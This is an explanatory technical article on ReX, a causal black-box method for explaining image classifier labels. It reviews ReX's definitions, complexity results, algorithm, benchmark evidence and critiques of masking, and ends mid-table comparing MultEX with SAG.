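# ReX: Hana Chockler's causal explanations of black-box image classifiers

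## How ReX defines and computes an explanation

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "bus" or "starfish", along with a confidence. The label depends on millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from them why a particular picture got its label. Explanation methods try to show why, most of them by ranking the picture's pixels by importance. ReX goes further and looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to get the same label when a fixed value replaces every other pixel. This replacement is called masking, and the fixed value is the masking value. ReX is a black-box method, which means it sends altered pictures to the classifier and uses only the outputs, not the network's internals or gradients. It can therefore be used on proprietary systems, which are common in healthcare.

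All such methods have difficulty with fidelity, which is how far an explanation reflects what the classifier uses rather than what a person would point to. A highlighted bus looks convincing whether or not the classifier relied on the bus. So it matters exactly what a ReX explanation means, and how much of that is still true when a program has to compute the explanation in a few seconds.

ReX is the work of Hana Chockler and David Kelly of King's College London, Daniel Kroening of Amazon, Youcheng Sun of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and several colleagues. The project's history page, *Background information*, starts with DeepCover, a 2020 tool that ranked pixels using statistical fault localisation, a software debugging technique. A March 2021 preprint, *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021), introduced causality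 and called its program CET. The version presented at that year's ICCV, a computer vision conference, was *Explanations for Occluded Images* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021), which built the method into DeepCover and renamed it DC-Causal. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), in the June 2026 volume of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, gives the fullest account of the method, under the name ReX and with revised definitions.

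### The causal model

ReX is based on actual causality, a theory that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to define when one particular event caused another. The theory describes a situation with variables and equations that specify how some variables depend on others. One then intervenes by setting a variable by hand and looks at what changes.

For images, the model has one variable per pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. It also has a single output variable, O, which is 1 if the classifier gives the partly masked picture the same top label as the original, and 0 otherwise. The equation for O contains the whole network, which is how the model represents a black box.

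ReX's causal model has no arrows between pixels. It treats them as causally independent because masking one pixel doesn't change any other. Other black-box methods assume this too, but Chockler and colleagues defend it as accurate for images and not just convenient. They grant that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, since photographs show real objects. But a classifier works on an array of numbers, and painting over part of the array leaves the remaining numbers unchanged. Similarly, when a real person steps in front of a real bus, the pixels outside the person's outline don't change. They concede that the assumption may fail for concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and then derive the label from them, and for other models said to learn causes and not only correlations.

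This seems right, but it shows only that one can change pixels separately. A network trained on whole photographs may still treat a mostly blank picture differently from a normal one, and ReX gets all its evidence from pictures with parts blanked out.

### What counts as an explanation

Start from the fully masked picture, with every variable at 0. A set of pixels is an explanation of the label if it meets two conditions:

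- Sufficiency: setting the variables of this set to 1, and leaving all others at 0, makes O equal to 1.
- Minimality: no strict subset of the set does the same.

A minimal set of pixels need not be the smallest, because the same image can have one minimal set of twenty pixels and another, in a different place, of two hundred.

If the classifier gives the blank picture a different label from the original, a set of pixels is an explanation exactly when masking those pixels is an actual cause of the original label's absence. If the blank picture gets the original label, the only explanation is the empty set, because no pixels are needed to produce that label.

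Whether a set of pixels is sufficient also depends on the masking value. Chockler and colleagues consider a stricter definition, similar to a 2018 method named Anchors, under which the chosen pixels would have to secure the label whatever the rest of the picture contained. They reject it because it gives "significantly less intuitive results" on images, which is a slightly awkward reason for a method promoted for its formal rigour. A ReX explanation is therefore a claim about one background only. According to ReX's *Configuration* page, the default masking value is 0, inserted after the program has normalised the picture. Where normalisation subtracts the average colour of the training images, 0 represents that average colour, not black.

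For example, suppose an image is divided into quarters A, B, C and D, each treated as one pixel, and the classifier gives the image its original label exactly when D is visible or A and C are both visible. There are then two explanations, {D} and {A, C}, and B belongs to neither. The set {A, D} is sufficient but not minimal, because D alone is sufficient.

### Two definitions of responsibility

To find explanations, ReX first ranks pixels by their degree of responsibility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a pixel contributes causally to the label. Chockler and Halpern introduced the general measure in 2004. The version for images changed between 2021 and 2026.

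In 2021 Chockler and colleagues started from the full image and asked which other pixels must be masked before masking a given pixel changes the label. A pixel is a cause of the label if there is a set of other pixels, called the witness set, such that masking any or all of them leaves the label unchanged, but masking all of them together with the pixel changes it. The pixel's responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the size of its smallest witness set. A pixel that can change the label by itself has an empty witness set and scores 1, while a pixel with no witness set scores 0.

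The 2026 definition starts from the blank picture. The responsibility of a pixel is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does. On the toy image the two definitions give different rankings:

| Quarter | Smallest witness set | Responsibility (2021) | Smallest explanation containing it | Responsibility (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {D} | 1/2 | {A, C} | 1/2 |
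| B | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| C | {D} | 1/2 | {A, C} | 1/2 |
| D | {A} or {C} | 1/2 | {D} | 1 |

Masking D alone doesn't change the label, because A and C together are still enough for it. If A is masked first, the label stays the same while D is visible, but masking D then changes it. So under the older definition, k is 1 and D scores 1/2, the same as A and C. The newer definition separates D from the others because D is enough by itself.

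The 2021 definition can also give the higher score. If the classifier gave the label exactly when A and C were both visible, each would score 1 under the 2021 definition, because masking either one would change the label, but only 1/2 under the 2026 definition.

### Why nobody computes this exactly

Checking sufficiency takes one query to the classifier, but checking minimality can take far more. A set of 140 pixels has more than 10^42 subsets, and removing pixels one at a time does not prove minimality, because a network can lose a label when one pixel disappears and regain it when several more do.

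In 2021 Chockler and colleagues classed the problem as DP-complete. DP contains the problems in which a "yes" needs two facts, one that a short certificate can prove and one that a short counterexample could refute. In 2026 Chockler and colleagues prove that, in their simple model, deciding whether a given set is an explanation is co-NP-complete. In co-NP problems, every "no" has a short counterexample that is quick to check, which here is a smaller set that still gets the label. The certificate is not needed because one query shows whether the set is sufficient.

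The proof that the problem is as hard as anything in co-NP uses an artificial classifier built from an arbitrary logical formula with one variable per pixel. The classifier returns the label when either the formula is true or all pixels are visible, but not both. If no assignment makes the formula true, only the full picture gets the label, so the full set of pixels is an explanation. If some assignment makes it true, either a smaller set of pixels also gets the label or the full picture doesn't, so the full set is not an explanation. A fast test for explanations would therefore also be a fast test for whether a formula is unsatisfiable, a standard hard problem with no known efficient general method.

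Computing responsibility exactly is also hard, because it amounts to a binary search over the possible sizes of an explanation, with a hard problem of this kind to solve at each step. The proof concerns worst cases, and ReX assumes that real photographs are easier to handle than adversarially built formulas.

### The algorithm

Chockler and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, still labels the photograph "bus".

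ReX first cuts the picture at random into four rectangular blocks, which it calls superpixels. In other explanation tools, a superpixel is a patch of similar colour or texture supplied by a separate segmentation program, which ReX does not need. ReX then makes mutants, copies of the picture in which some superpixels are visible and the rest are masked. Four superpixels have 15 non-empty combinations, and the one with everything visible is the original, which leaves 14 queries, one per mutant. In the toy image, nine of the mutants would keep the label. B is visible in four of those nine although it contributes nothing, so counting how often a superpixel appears would not be enough to measure its contribution.

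ReX uses the answers to compute a responsibility for each superpixel, but the 2026 article is inconsistent about how. Its Algorithm 1 still prints the 2021 formula, 1/(k+1), where k is the number of masked superpixels, while the example in the text follows the new definition. In that example, the left half of the picture consists of two superpixels and contains the explanation, and each of the two gets 0.5. Under the old formula, each would get 1 if both were indispensable. The two versions would agree if k counted the other superpixels left visible, so the line in Algorithm 1 is most likely left over from the 2021 version.

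The tool's documentation does not fully establish which formula it uses. The reference page for ReX's *resp_maps* lists a responsibility function that takes a single mutant and an update step that goes through all mutants that kept the label, but it gives no formula. The function's single-mutant input suggests the 2026 definition, which needs only the number of visible superpixels in that mutant, whereas the 2021 score requires a comparison with the result of further masking.

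ReX then refines a combination that kept the label by cutting each of its superpixels into four again and running the same queries on the smaller blocks. When two superpixels are sufficient only together, masking one while studying the other would lose the label, so ReX holds the first at its original values while it subdivides the second, and then swaps them. Refinement stops when a block has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four blocks have the same responsibility. The second case arises, for instance, when the important object sits in the exact centre, and ReX then has to start again from a different cut.

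Because a single random partition can mislead in this way, ReX repeats the process from N random starting partitions, 20 by default. In each round, it divides a block's responsibility evenly among its pixels, so for the same block score, each pixel in a small block receives more than each pixel in a large one. ReX then averages the rounds to produce the responsibility map. For the bus image, the map is crude after one round. With more rounds, two peaks appear, one on each side of the person. By round 100, the higher peak is around the rear tyre, and the other has shrunk but is still present.

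In the last step, ReX builds an explanation by starting from a blank picture and adding pixels from the top of the ranking until the original label returns. ReX extracted two different explanations from the bus map after 30 rounds. One uses only the rear tyre. The other combines the front tyre with a small rectangle of the rear one, which suggests that the front tyre by itself is not enough for this classifier.

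The settings have become much finer since the preprint. In CET, Chockler and colleagues used 50 starting partitions but stopped refining once a block was narrower or shorter than a tenth of the image, about 22 pixels for a 224-pixel-wide image.

The 2026 article proves a bound of O(2^s nN) calls to the classifier, where s is the number of superpixels per cut (four), n the number of pixels and N the number of starting partitions. The number of calls therefore grows at most linearly with the size of the picture, not exponentially. Ignoring constant factors, the bound allows about 8 million calls for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and 10 rounds, but actual runs make far fewer. In the tutorial for ReX, a run of 10 rounds on a photograph of a ladybird examined 1,106 mutants, of which 343 kept the label, and returned an explanation of 140 pixels, or 0.28% of the picture.

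### Where the approximation enters

ReX saves computation by refining only the superpixels it has already found to matter. This assumes that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible superpixels, which could fail if an important pixel is surrounded by unimportant ones. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen, especially in adversarial images, which someone has altered to fool a classifier, but report that they do not encounter it in practice. By default, ReX prunes further, refining only the combination with the smallest visible area among those that kept the label. In the toy image, with equal quarters, it would refine {D} and not {A, C} in that round.

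The greedy extraction can also return a redundant part of the image, even if ReX has the exact 2021 scores. In the toy image, A, C and D tie at 1/2, and the definition doesn't specify which to add first. If the order is A, D, C, the procedure adds A without getting the label, then adds D, gets the label and stops. It returns {A, D}, in which A is redundant. Two of the six possible orders end with a redundant quarter. The toy image therefore refutes the 2021 claim by Chockler and colleagues that no pixel can be removed from the result without altering the classification. They conceded only that the result might not be the smallest possible.

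The 2026 article withdraws the claim that ReX's explanations are minimal. It says that an explanation is sufficient but "might not be minimal", though it describes explanations of real images as very close to minimal. The home page of ReX's documentation still describes explanations as "sufficient, minimal".

The new definition of responsibility fixes this example, since D now ranks first and the procedure stops there, but it does not fix the greedy step in general. If the label instead needed either A and C together or B and D together, every quarter would score 1/2 under the 2026 definition, and adding them in the order A, B, C would yield {A, B, C}, with B redundant. The published algorithm lacks a second pass that tries dropping each pixel in turn, which would catch the redundancy in both examples using one query per pixel.

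In practice the tool adds a little more slack, because it inserts pixels in chunks of 10 before checking the label again. It is hard to say how much all this matters on a photograph, but the ladybird example gives a hint. Another ResNet50 run on the same file, shown on the documentation's home page, produced an explanation of 20 pixels (0.04% of the picture), compared with 140 in the tutorial. If both runs used the same version of the network, the tutorial's explanation was seven times as large as it needed to be. It could still have been minimal in the technical sense, as a different set with no unnecessary pixels.

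ReX checks sufficiency directly by querying the classifier, so this is the safer half of the definition. However, the definition requires only the same top label, which a tiny set of pixels often gets with very low confidence. According to the ReX configuration page, a set that passes when the classifier processes 64 images at a time can fail when it processes one, because of rounding errors. Users can set a minimum confidence to avoid this, but this makes explanations larger.

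ReX's ranking can be checked directly only in cases small enough for exact computation. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches* (2025) does this for classifiers that are Boolean formulas. It computes exact responsibility values and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two distributions, to measure how far the output of several explanation tools is from them. A variant of ReX adapted to formulas, b-rex, came significantly closer than all the other tools. This result is encouraging for ReX's approximation of responsibility, but most of the other tools are not designed to estimate responsibility.

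## Partly hidden objects and the evidence for fidelity

A photograph has far too many pixels for such an exact check, but occlusion allows a partial one. Suppose someone pastes a patch over part of a starfish and the classifier still returns "starfish". The patch shows nothing of the animal, and the classifier gave the same label without it, so the explanation should not include the patch's pixels. This test doesn't establish which pixels the explanation should include, but it can identify some wrong explanations without relying on anyone's sense of what looks right.

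Occlusion also makes the task harder. Photographs in ImageNet, the standard labelled collection, mostly show objects in full view, and their explanations usually form one connected region. In the bus photograph, the evidence lay on both sides of the person, so a method that highlights a single region could include the person too.

### The 2021 experiments

In 2021 Chockler and colleagues made the Photo Bombing dataset by adding patches to ImageNet photographs and recording where each patch was. More than 60% of the explanations from ReX (then called DC-Causal) did not overlap the patch. They describe this as 20% better than the next tool, RISE, a black-box method that ranks pixels by testing the picture under many random masks. But they also write that ReX's explanations, though smaller than RISE's, have "a higher overlap with the occlusions". The two statements are compatible only if ReX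 avoids the patch more often but covers more of it when it fails. They don't say whether this happened, and one of the statements may be a mistake.

They also used photographs from MS-COCO, another standard collection, in which real objects hide one another. Nobody had recorded the hidden areas, so they measured the size of the explanations. The classifier was a Compositional Net, a network designed for occluded objects. ReX's explanations covered under 13% of the pixels on average, compared with 37.8% for DeepCover's older statistical method. Given only the top 20% of pixels in ReX's ranking, the classifier labelled 80% of the pictures correctly.

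ReX had no such lead on unoccluded pictures. It came a close third on the "Roaming Panda" images, which are ImageNet photographs with a panda pasted in. The score is the area shared by the explanation and the panda, divided by their combined area.

A separate check used images of 4 by 4 pixels, whose 65,536 subsets of pixels are few enough to search exactly. ReX's explanations were optimal in over 96% of cases. That is good evidence for the approximation, but two rounds of cutting can reduce such an image to single pixels. A photograph needs many more rounds, so errors have more chances to accumulate.

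Chockler and colleagues also varied the masking colour from black to white and found that it changed the average overlap with the patch by less than 4%. They conclude that the colour hardly matters. But the test measured only overlap with the patch, and an explanation could move from one arm of the starfish to another and still avoid the patch.

### The 2026 benchmark

The 2026 article contains a much larger comparison. Chockler and colleagues ran it on three classifiers: ResNet50, ViT (a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of square tiles) and ConvNext, a modernised relative of ResNet. The pictures came from ImageNet, Photo Bombing, and two datasets with outlines that people drew around the objects, VOC2012 and ECSSD. ReX had eight rivals, of which RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP are black-box methods:

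- RISE, as above, uses random masks.
- LIME divides the picture into segments of similar colour or texture, switches them on and off, and fits a simple model to the classifier's answers.
- KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, a measure from game theory of how much each player contributes to a joint result.
- Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map.
- LRP passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. It ran only on ResNet50.
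- Integrated Gradients fades the picture in from a blank one and adds up the gradients on the way.
- GradientSHAP approximates Shapley values with gradients.
- NoiseTunnel adds noise to the picture before applying another method, here Integrated Gradients, to get a smoother map.

These tools rank pixels but don't extract a sufficient set. To compare sizes, Chockler and colleagues applied ReX's extraction step to every ranking.

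Chockler and colleagues also measured insertion and deletion curves, which were introduced in the 2018 RISE paper. An insertion curve starts from a fully masked picture and tracks the classifier's confidence in the original label as pixels are revealed in ranked order. If the ranking is good, confidence rises early and the area under the curve is large. A deletion curve starts from the full picture and masks pixels in the same order, so a small area is supposed to be better. They divided both areas by the confidence on the original picture. An insertion score can therefore exceed 1, because a classifier may be more confident with only the highest-ranked pixels than with the whole picture.

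For ResNet50, ReX and its closest competitors scored as follows. The times are approximate and cover only the production of the map.

| Tool | Explanation area, ImageNet | Insertion score, ImageNet | Share of explanation outside the patch, Photo Bombing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.97 | 4 s |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.85 | almost none |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 4 s |
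| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 10 s |

With extraction included, ReX takes about 6 seconds and Grad-CAM about 4. So ReX is fast for a black-box method, and doing without gradients adds little time.

### Does ReX beat the other tools?

ReX's explanations are the smallest in all twelve combinations of classifier and dataset. However, ReX is designed to minimise size, and the other methods' maps went through an extraction step they were not designed for. LIME, for instance, gives every pixel in a segment the same score, so its scores don't determine which of those pixels to add first.

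ReX's advantage also shrinks when the task is to match the classifier's confidence as well as its label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) compared ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM on three classifiers. Recovering just the label took about 4% of the image on average with ReX's ranking and about 14% with LIME's. Matching the original confidence as well took 53% with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM. ReX seems much better at finding a tiny sufficient set, but only slightly better at ranking the rest of the image.

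On insertion, the 2026 article's claim that ReX "outperforms the other tools" is too strong. ReX has the best score in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, including all four with ResNet50. With ViT, LIME beats it on every dataset (0.73 against 0.69 on ImageNet), and with ConvNext both LIME and Grad-CAM beat it on Photo Bombing. The gradient methods score much better on deletion. On ImageNet with ResNet50, GradientSHAP scores 0.10 and ReX scores 0.34. Chockler and colleagues don't accept a low deletion score as a sign of quality, for reasons related to images that have several explanations.

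Results against the human outlines are also mixed. On ECSSD with ResNet50, Grad-CAM places 67% of its explanation inside the outline, LIME 65% and ReX 62%. LIME also leads ReX with ViT, by 0.55 to 0.53. (The article's text gives this pair as 0.73 and 0.72, which appear to be the insertion scores.) On VOC2012 with ResNet50, ReX is far ahead, with 64% against 32% for the best rival. This is odd because every other tool falls to between about half and two thirds of its ECSSD score, while ReX scores slightly higher than before. The same happens with the other two classifiers. Chockler and colleagues don't explain the difference, and it would be worth checking the calculation before relying much on this lead.

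ReX's score of 0.97 for avoiding the patch is a real achievement, but a smaller one than it appears, because pixels chosen at random would probably score about 0.92. KernelSHAP's explanations on Photo Bombing with ResNet50 cover 66% of the picture, which is hardly locating anything, yet 0.92 of their area lies outside the patch. The score is also 0.92 with ViT, where they cover 52%, and with ConvNext, where they cover 38%. Random pixels would produce the same score if the patches took up about 8% of the picture. The article doesn't give the patch sizes, so this chance level is an inference. If it is right, ReX puts about a third as many of its pixels on the patch as random selection would. Grad-CAM does worse than chance, perhaps because the patches sit near the object and its coarse map covers both.

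The 2026 patches are also plain black, which probably makes the test easier for ReX. A black rectangle looks much like a masked area, so revealing it gives the classifier little new information. A person in front of a bus, by contrast, has a face, clothes and edges that can all affect the label.

### Three meanings of fidelity

These measurements bear on three different claims that one might make about an explanation:

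- Sufficiency: the classifier returns the original label when it sees only these pixels.
- Reliance: the classifier relied on these pixels when it labelled the full picture.
- Agreement with people: a person would have chosen these pixels.

ReX's explanations are sufficient by construction, and comparing them with the outlines measures their agreement with people. Most users want to know which pixels the classifier relied on. The planted patch tests this only negatively, by identifying some pixels that the classifier should not have needed.

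A set of pixels can be sufficient for a label without the classifier relying on it in the full picture. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50 labels a photograph "ladybug" and gives the same label to a small set of its pixels. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text) changes the label to "adolescent newt". So the classifier's response to a few pixels in isolation can be a poor guide to what those pixels do in the full picture.

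Kelly and Chockler therefore add a test of necessity, in which they mask the chosen pixels, leave everything else visible, and check that the label changes. They call a minimal set that passes both tests a complete explanation. In one photograph of a colobus monkey, the complete explanation centres on the muzzle, and masking those pixels changes the label to "guenon", another monkey. This is much better evidence that ResNet50 used the muzzle, at least to decide which kind of monkey it was. Kelly and Chockler also prove that for classifiers like the one in the ladybug example, a sufficient set and a necessary set can have no pixels in common.

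A necessity test can also miss regions that the classifier uses. If a picture contains two sufficient sets, masking one may leave the label unchanged because the other is enough to produce it, even if the classifier normally uses both. And a sufficient set can preserve the label but lose most of the confidence. ResNet50 recognised a washbasin with confidence 0.60 in the full picture but only 0.04 in the sufficient set, and matching the original confidence took 82% of the picture.

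Pixels can also be sufficient for a classification without showing anything people recognise. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small photographs in ten classes. They kept the 5% of pixels that mattered most to a network's classification and masked the rest. The networks classified these remnants as accurately as the full pictures, although people could see nothing recognisable in them. New networks trained only on the remnants lost little accuracy on the remnants of unseen pictures. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns in the benchmark. An explanation that looks like nonsense may therefore accurately describe a classifier that relies on patterns people don't recognise. However, they used a trained network to select the pixels,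 so the positions of the pixels may themselves have revealed some of the labels.

### A test where the true answer is known

Testing directly what a classifier relies on requires one whose workings are known, such as a Boolean formula. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) generated ten random formulas for each size from 3 to 10 variables. They embedded these in inputs of 12 variables, so that some variables were irrelevant. For the methods that need gradients, they trained neural networks to reproduce the formulas perfectly. B-ReX, the adapted version of ReX, came closest to the exact responsibility values, which follow the 2021 definition.

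A Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0 means a perfect match with the exact values. On the hardest formulas, which have ten variables and may include NOT and XOR ("one or the other but not both"), B-ReX scored 0.072, Integrated Gradients 0.105, exact Shapley values 0.269 and KernelSHAP 0.303. On formulas with only AND and OR, B-ReX scored 0.046, and the next best method, the gradient-based DeepLift, scored 0.072.

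A stricter test measures how often a tool's top-ranked variables are exactly the relevant ones. B-ReX was right at least 98% of the time on formulas built from a single kind of operator. On a formula that joins two XORs with an AND, it scored 64%, while two gradient methods scored 77% and 73%. On a family of ten-variable formulas containing XOR, B-ReX had the best result of all the tools, but it was only 38%. This test uses an older, all-or-nothing definition of relevance that Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues dispute. In "true OR true", for example, neither input can change the result alone, so the older definition counts neither as relevant, while they argue that both are.

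This is the best available evidence that ReX's general approach can recover what a classifier depends on, but the test was very different from explaining photographs. B-ReX chooses its partitions differently from ReX, and it was tested on 12 inputs rather than 50,000 pixels. Masking also means something different in the two cases. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues mask a variable by setting it to a third value, "unassigned", and three-valued logic defines what the formula should then return. No such rule defines what a classifier should return for a photograph with most of its pixels missing.

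### Are masked pictures a fair test?

All of ReX's evidence comes from partly blanked images, and a classifier's outputs on these may reflect how it handles blank rectangles more than how it recognises a bus.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect by blacking out square patches of ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and its predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its wrong predictions had little to do with the content. They then ran LIME with eight masking colours and compared the features it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the explanations were hardly more alike than random ones would be.

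For ReX, this could cause errors in both directions. If a mutant loses the label because of its black rectangles, ReX will underrate the pixels that are still visible. If the original label happens to be "crossword puzzle", the rectangles may help to produce it. The 2021 finding on masking colour doesn't settle this, because it was based on overlap with a patch, not on whether the explanations stayed the same.

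A sceptic could answer that all this is still the classifier's real behaviour. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) address this answer in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, which gives the most careful version of the objection. They accept that, for one trained model, replacing part of the input is undoubtedly what caused a drop in confidence. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and on inputs unlike any in training, the model's output depends much more on accidents such as the random starting weights. In their example, a model learns to judge single words as positive or negative. To explain a judgement, a tool swaps the word for a placeholder that the model has never seen, so the explanation depends on an output that no data shaped.

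Their experiments are on text, but Carter and colleagues report a consistent result on images. One network classified its own 5% remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but another network of the same design, trained from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. We would expect this if sufficient sets partly reflect accidents of training, but also if the two networks had learned different real patterns, in which case their explanations ought to differ.

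Most of the proposed fixes don't suit a black-box method. Hase and colleagues add masked examples to the training data, which lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on average, and Jain and colleagues find that similar retraining helps ResNets. With a vision transformer, one can drop the hidden tiles instead of painting over them. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, apply the mask inside the network, and argue that training on altered images does not stop a network from using the mask's shape as a clue. A hospital with a proprietary classifier can do none of these things, but it could try several backgrounds. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow different backgrounds, including another photograph, and can require a set to be sufficient against all of them. In their experiments, they used only the masking value 0.

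ReX's developers have replied to the objection in two ways. In the 2026 article, Chockler and colleagues argue for pixel independence partly by calling a photobombed picture "a perfectly valid image". But a picture with one patch on it is much more like the images a classifier is trained on than a picture with 97% of its pixels missing.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, address the problem more directly. They concede that "virtually every mutant" is unlike the training data, but reply that classifiers still label such pictures sensibly and that ReX's pixel sets nearly always lie inside or overlap a human outline. This is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems. ReX keeps only the mutants that retain the label, so its results will always include sensible answers. Overlap with a human outline shows agreement with people, which is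 not what the objection is about.

In their main study, they ran ReX on 15 classifiers from five families, using the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures and random seed. The average explanation covered 5.4% of the picture for EVA Giant (a billion-parameter transformer), 13–14% for three versions of ResNet152, and 23–25% for three Inception networks (an older convolutional design). Explanations of wrong labels were larger than those of right ones by about 2.6% of the picture.

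Kelly and colleagues suggest that the largest models' tiny explanations may be a sign of overfitting, and that Inception's large ones may show that it handles masked pictures poorly. If the second suggestion is right, explanation size depends on how well a classifier handles blank areas as well as how much of the object it needs, and nobody has yet separated the two. Explanation size also can't be predicted from the type of network alone. ViT had much larger explanations than ResNet50 in the 2026 benchmark, but here ViT Large, at 10%, had smaller ones than any ResNet152.

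The explanations also lie in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The coefficient ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 between the best models of different families, even on pictures that all of them labelled correctly. Differences in size explain some of the low overlap. At their average sizes, the explanations for EVA Giant and Inception V4 could not score above about 0.38 even if one lay entirely inside the other. But EVA Giant and the best ConvNext scored only 0.29, although their explanations are similar in size.

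## Images with more than one explanation

ResNet50 labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket". *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2024) reports three explanations for this label. Two contain part of the racket, and ResNet50 labels each of them "racket" with a confidence of about 0.23. The third is a patch of the player's shorts, which ResNet50 also labels "racket", with a confidence of 0.25.

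A tool that stopped after either of the racket explanations would have suggested that ResNet50 had learned what a racket looks like, and would have missed the shorts. Chockler and colleagues describe the shorts as a hidden misclassification. The label on the full photograph is correct, but ResNet50 may also label a picture as a racket when it shows a player without one. An earlier version of the paper reports the same result for VGG19, an older network, so the problem is not limited to ResNet50. Photographs of rackets tend to include tennis players, which is probably why both networks associate the two. The shorts are enough on their own to produce the label, but ResNet50 may not have relied on them in the full photograph.

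### How many explanations can an image have?

No explanation can contain another, because the larger one would not be minimal. By Sperner's theorem, an image of n pixels can therefore have at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) explanations, which is the number of ways to choose half of the pixels, rounding down. This limit is 6 for four pixels and a number with about 15,000 digits for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

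An image can reach this bound. Suppose every pixel in an image is green, and a classifier returns "green" whenever at least half of the pixels (rounded down) are green. Any set of exactly that many pixels is an explanation, because it is enough for the label and removing any pixel from it leaves too few. A four-pixel image therefore has six explanations, one for each possible pair of pixels.

Most of these explanations would be useless to a person, since many differ by a single pixel. Explanations that share no pixels can also look the same to a person. Chockler and colleagues cut a photograph of a dog into thin horizontal strips and kept the even strips in one copy and the odd strips in another. People see the same dog in both copies. A useful search therefore has to look for explanations in different parts of the image.

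Chockler and colleagues also state that constructing a different explanation, given a first one, is DP-complete. In their proof, they attach to a picture a known explanation of the same label from another picture. Finding a different explanation of the combined picture then means explaining the original one, so a second explanation is at least as hard to find as a first. However, they took the DP-completeness of finding a first explanation from a result about more general causal models. That result no longer supports their claim, because the 2026 proof shows that checking a single explanation is co-NP-complete.

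The claim of DP-completeness is almost certainly too strong. Checking whether a given set is a different explanation only adds a comparison with the known one, so this problem is also in co-NP. Deciding whether a different explanation exists is in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that is quick to check. Here the certificate is any sufficient set that lacks at least one pixel of the first explanation, because such a set must contain a different explanation. Neither problem could be DP-complete unless NP and co-NP were the same class, which hardly anyone believes. There is still no known method that is fast in every case, so the practical conclusion doesn't change.

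### How MultEX searches

MultEX, which the 2024 version of the paper calls MultiReX, starts from ReX's responsibility map, where separate explanations often appear as separate peaks. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It places a circular "searchlight" at a random position, masks everything outside the circle and queries the classifier.
2. If the original label does not come back, it enlarges the circle and tries again, up to a set number of times.
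3. If that fails, it shrinks the circle to its first size and moves it, favouring places where the average responsibility is higher.
4. Once the label comes back, it strips redundant pixels from inside the circle.
5. After running several searchlights, ten by default, it discards explanations that overlap too much.

ReX's ordinary extraction starts from the top of the whole ranking, so it usually finds the explanation at the highest peak. The searchlight can also find explanations at lower peaks. The released tool uses the map less than this suggests, because a searchlight that fails now jumps to a random position by default, according to ReX's *Multiple Explanations* page. Moving towards higher responsibility is optional. With five searchlights, the tool found four separate explanations for a photograph of a peacock.

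For step 4, the 2024 version uses a binary search over responsibility levels to find the highest cut-off at which the remaining pixels still get the label. This is fast, but it assumes that once the pixels get the label, lowering the cut-off further never loses it. Real classifiers can violate this assumption, as when adding a few pixels changed the label from ladybird to newt, so the explanation may include some redundant pixels.

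Step 5 measures overlap with the Dice coefficient. For two explanations E₁ and E₂ it is

D(E₁, E₂) = 2|E₁ ∩ E₂| / (|E₁| + |E₂|),

where the vertical bars stand for the number of pixels in a set. If one explanation has 100 pixels, another has 300, and they share 50, the coefficient is 100/400, or 0.25. MultEX keeps every explanation whose overlap with each of the others is within the user's bound. It then removes the one that overlaps most, recalculates, and repeats until no conflicts remain. Finding the largest acceptable subset is NP-hard, so this greedy procedure may throw away more than it needs to. The Dice coefficient would also let both striped dogs through, with a score of 0. It is the compact searchlight that makes such pairs unlikely.

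### The comparison with SAG

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents the main rival method, structured attention graphs (SAG). SAG divides a picture into a fixed 7 by 7 grid of patches. It builds several sets of patches in parallel, using an attention map to choose which patches to try next, and keeps the sets on which the classifier is most confident. A set counts as an explanation when the classifier's confidence in the original label reaches 90% of its value on the full picture.

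Chockler and colleagues ran both tools on 3,923 ImageNet pictures, looking for explanations that did not overlap. The table shows the share of pictures for which each tool found more than one such explanation.

| Classifier | MultEX, at least 90% of original confidence | SAG, at least 90% of original confidence | MultEX, default (no minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 48% | 30% | 92% |
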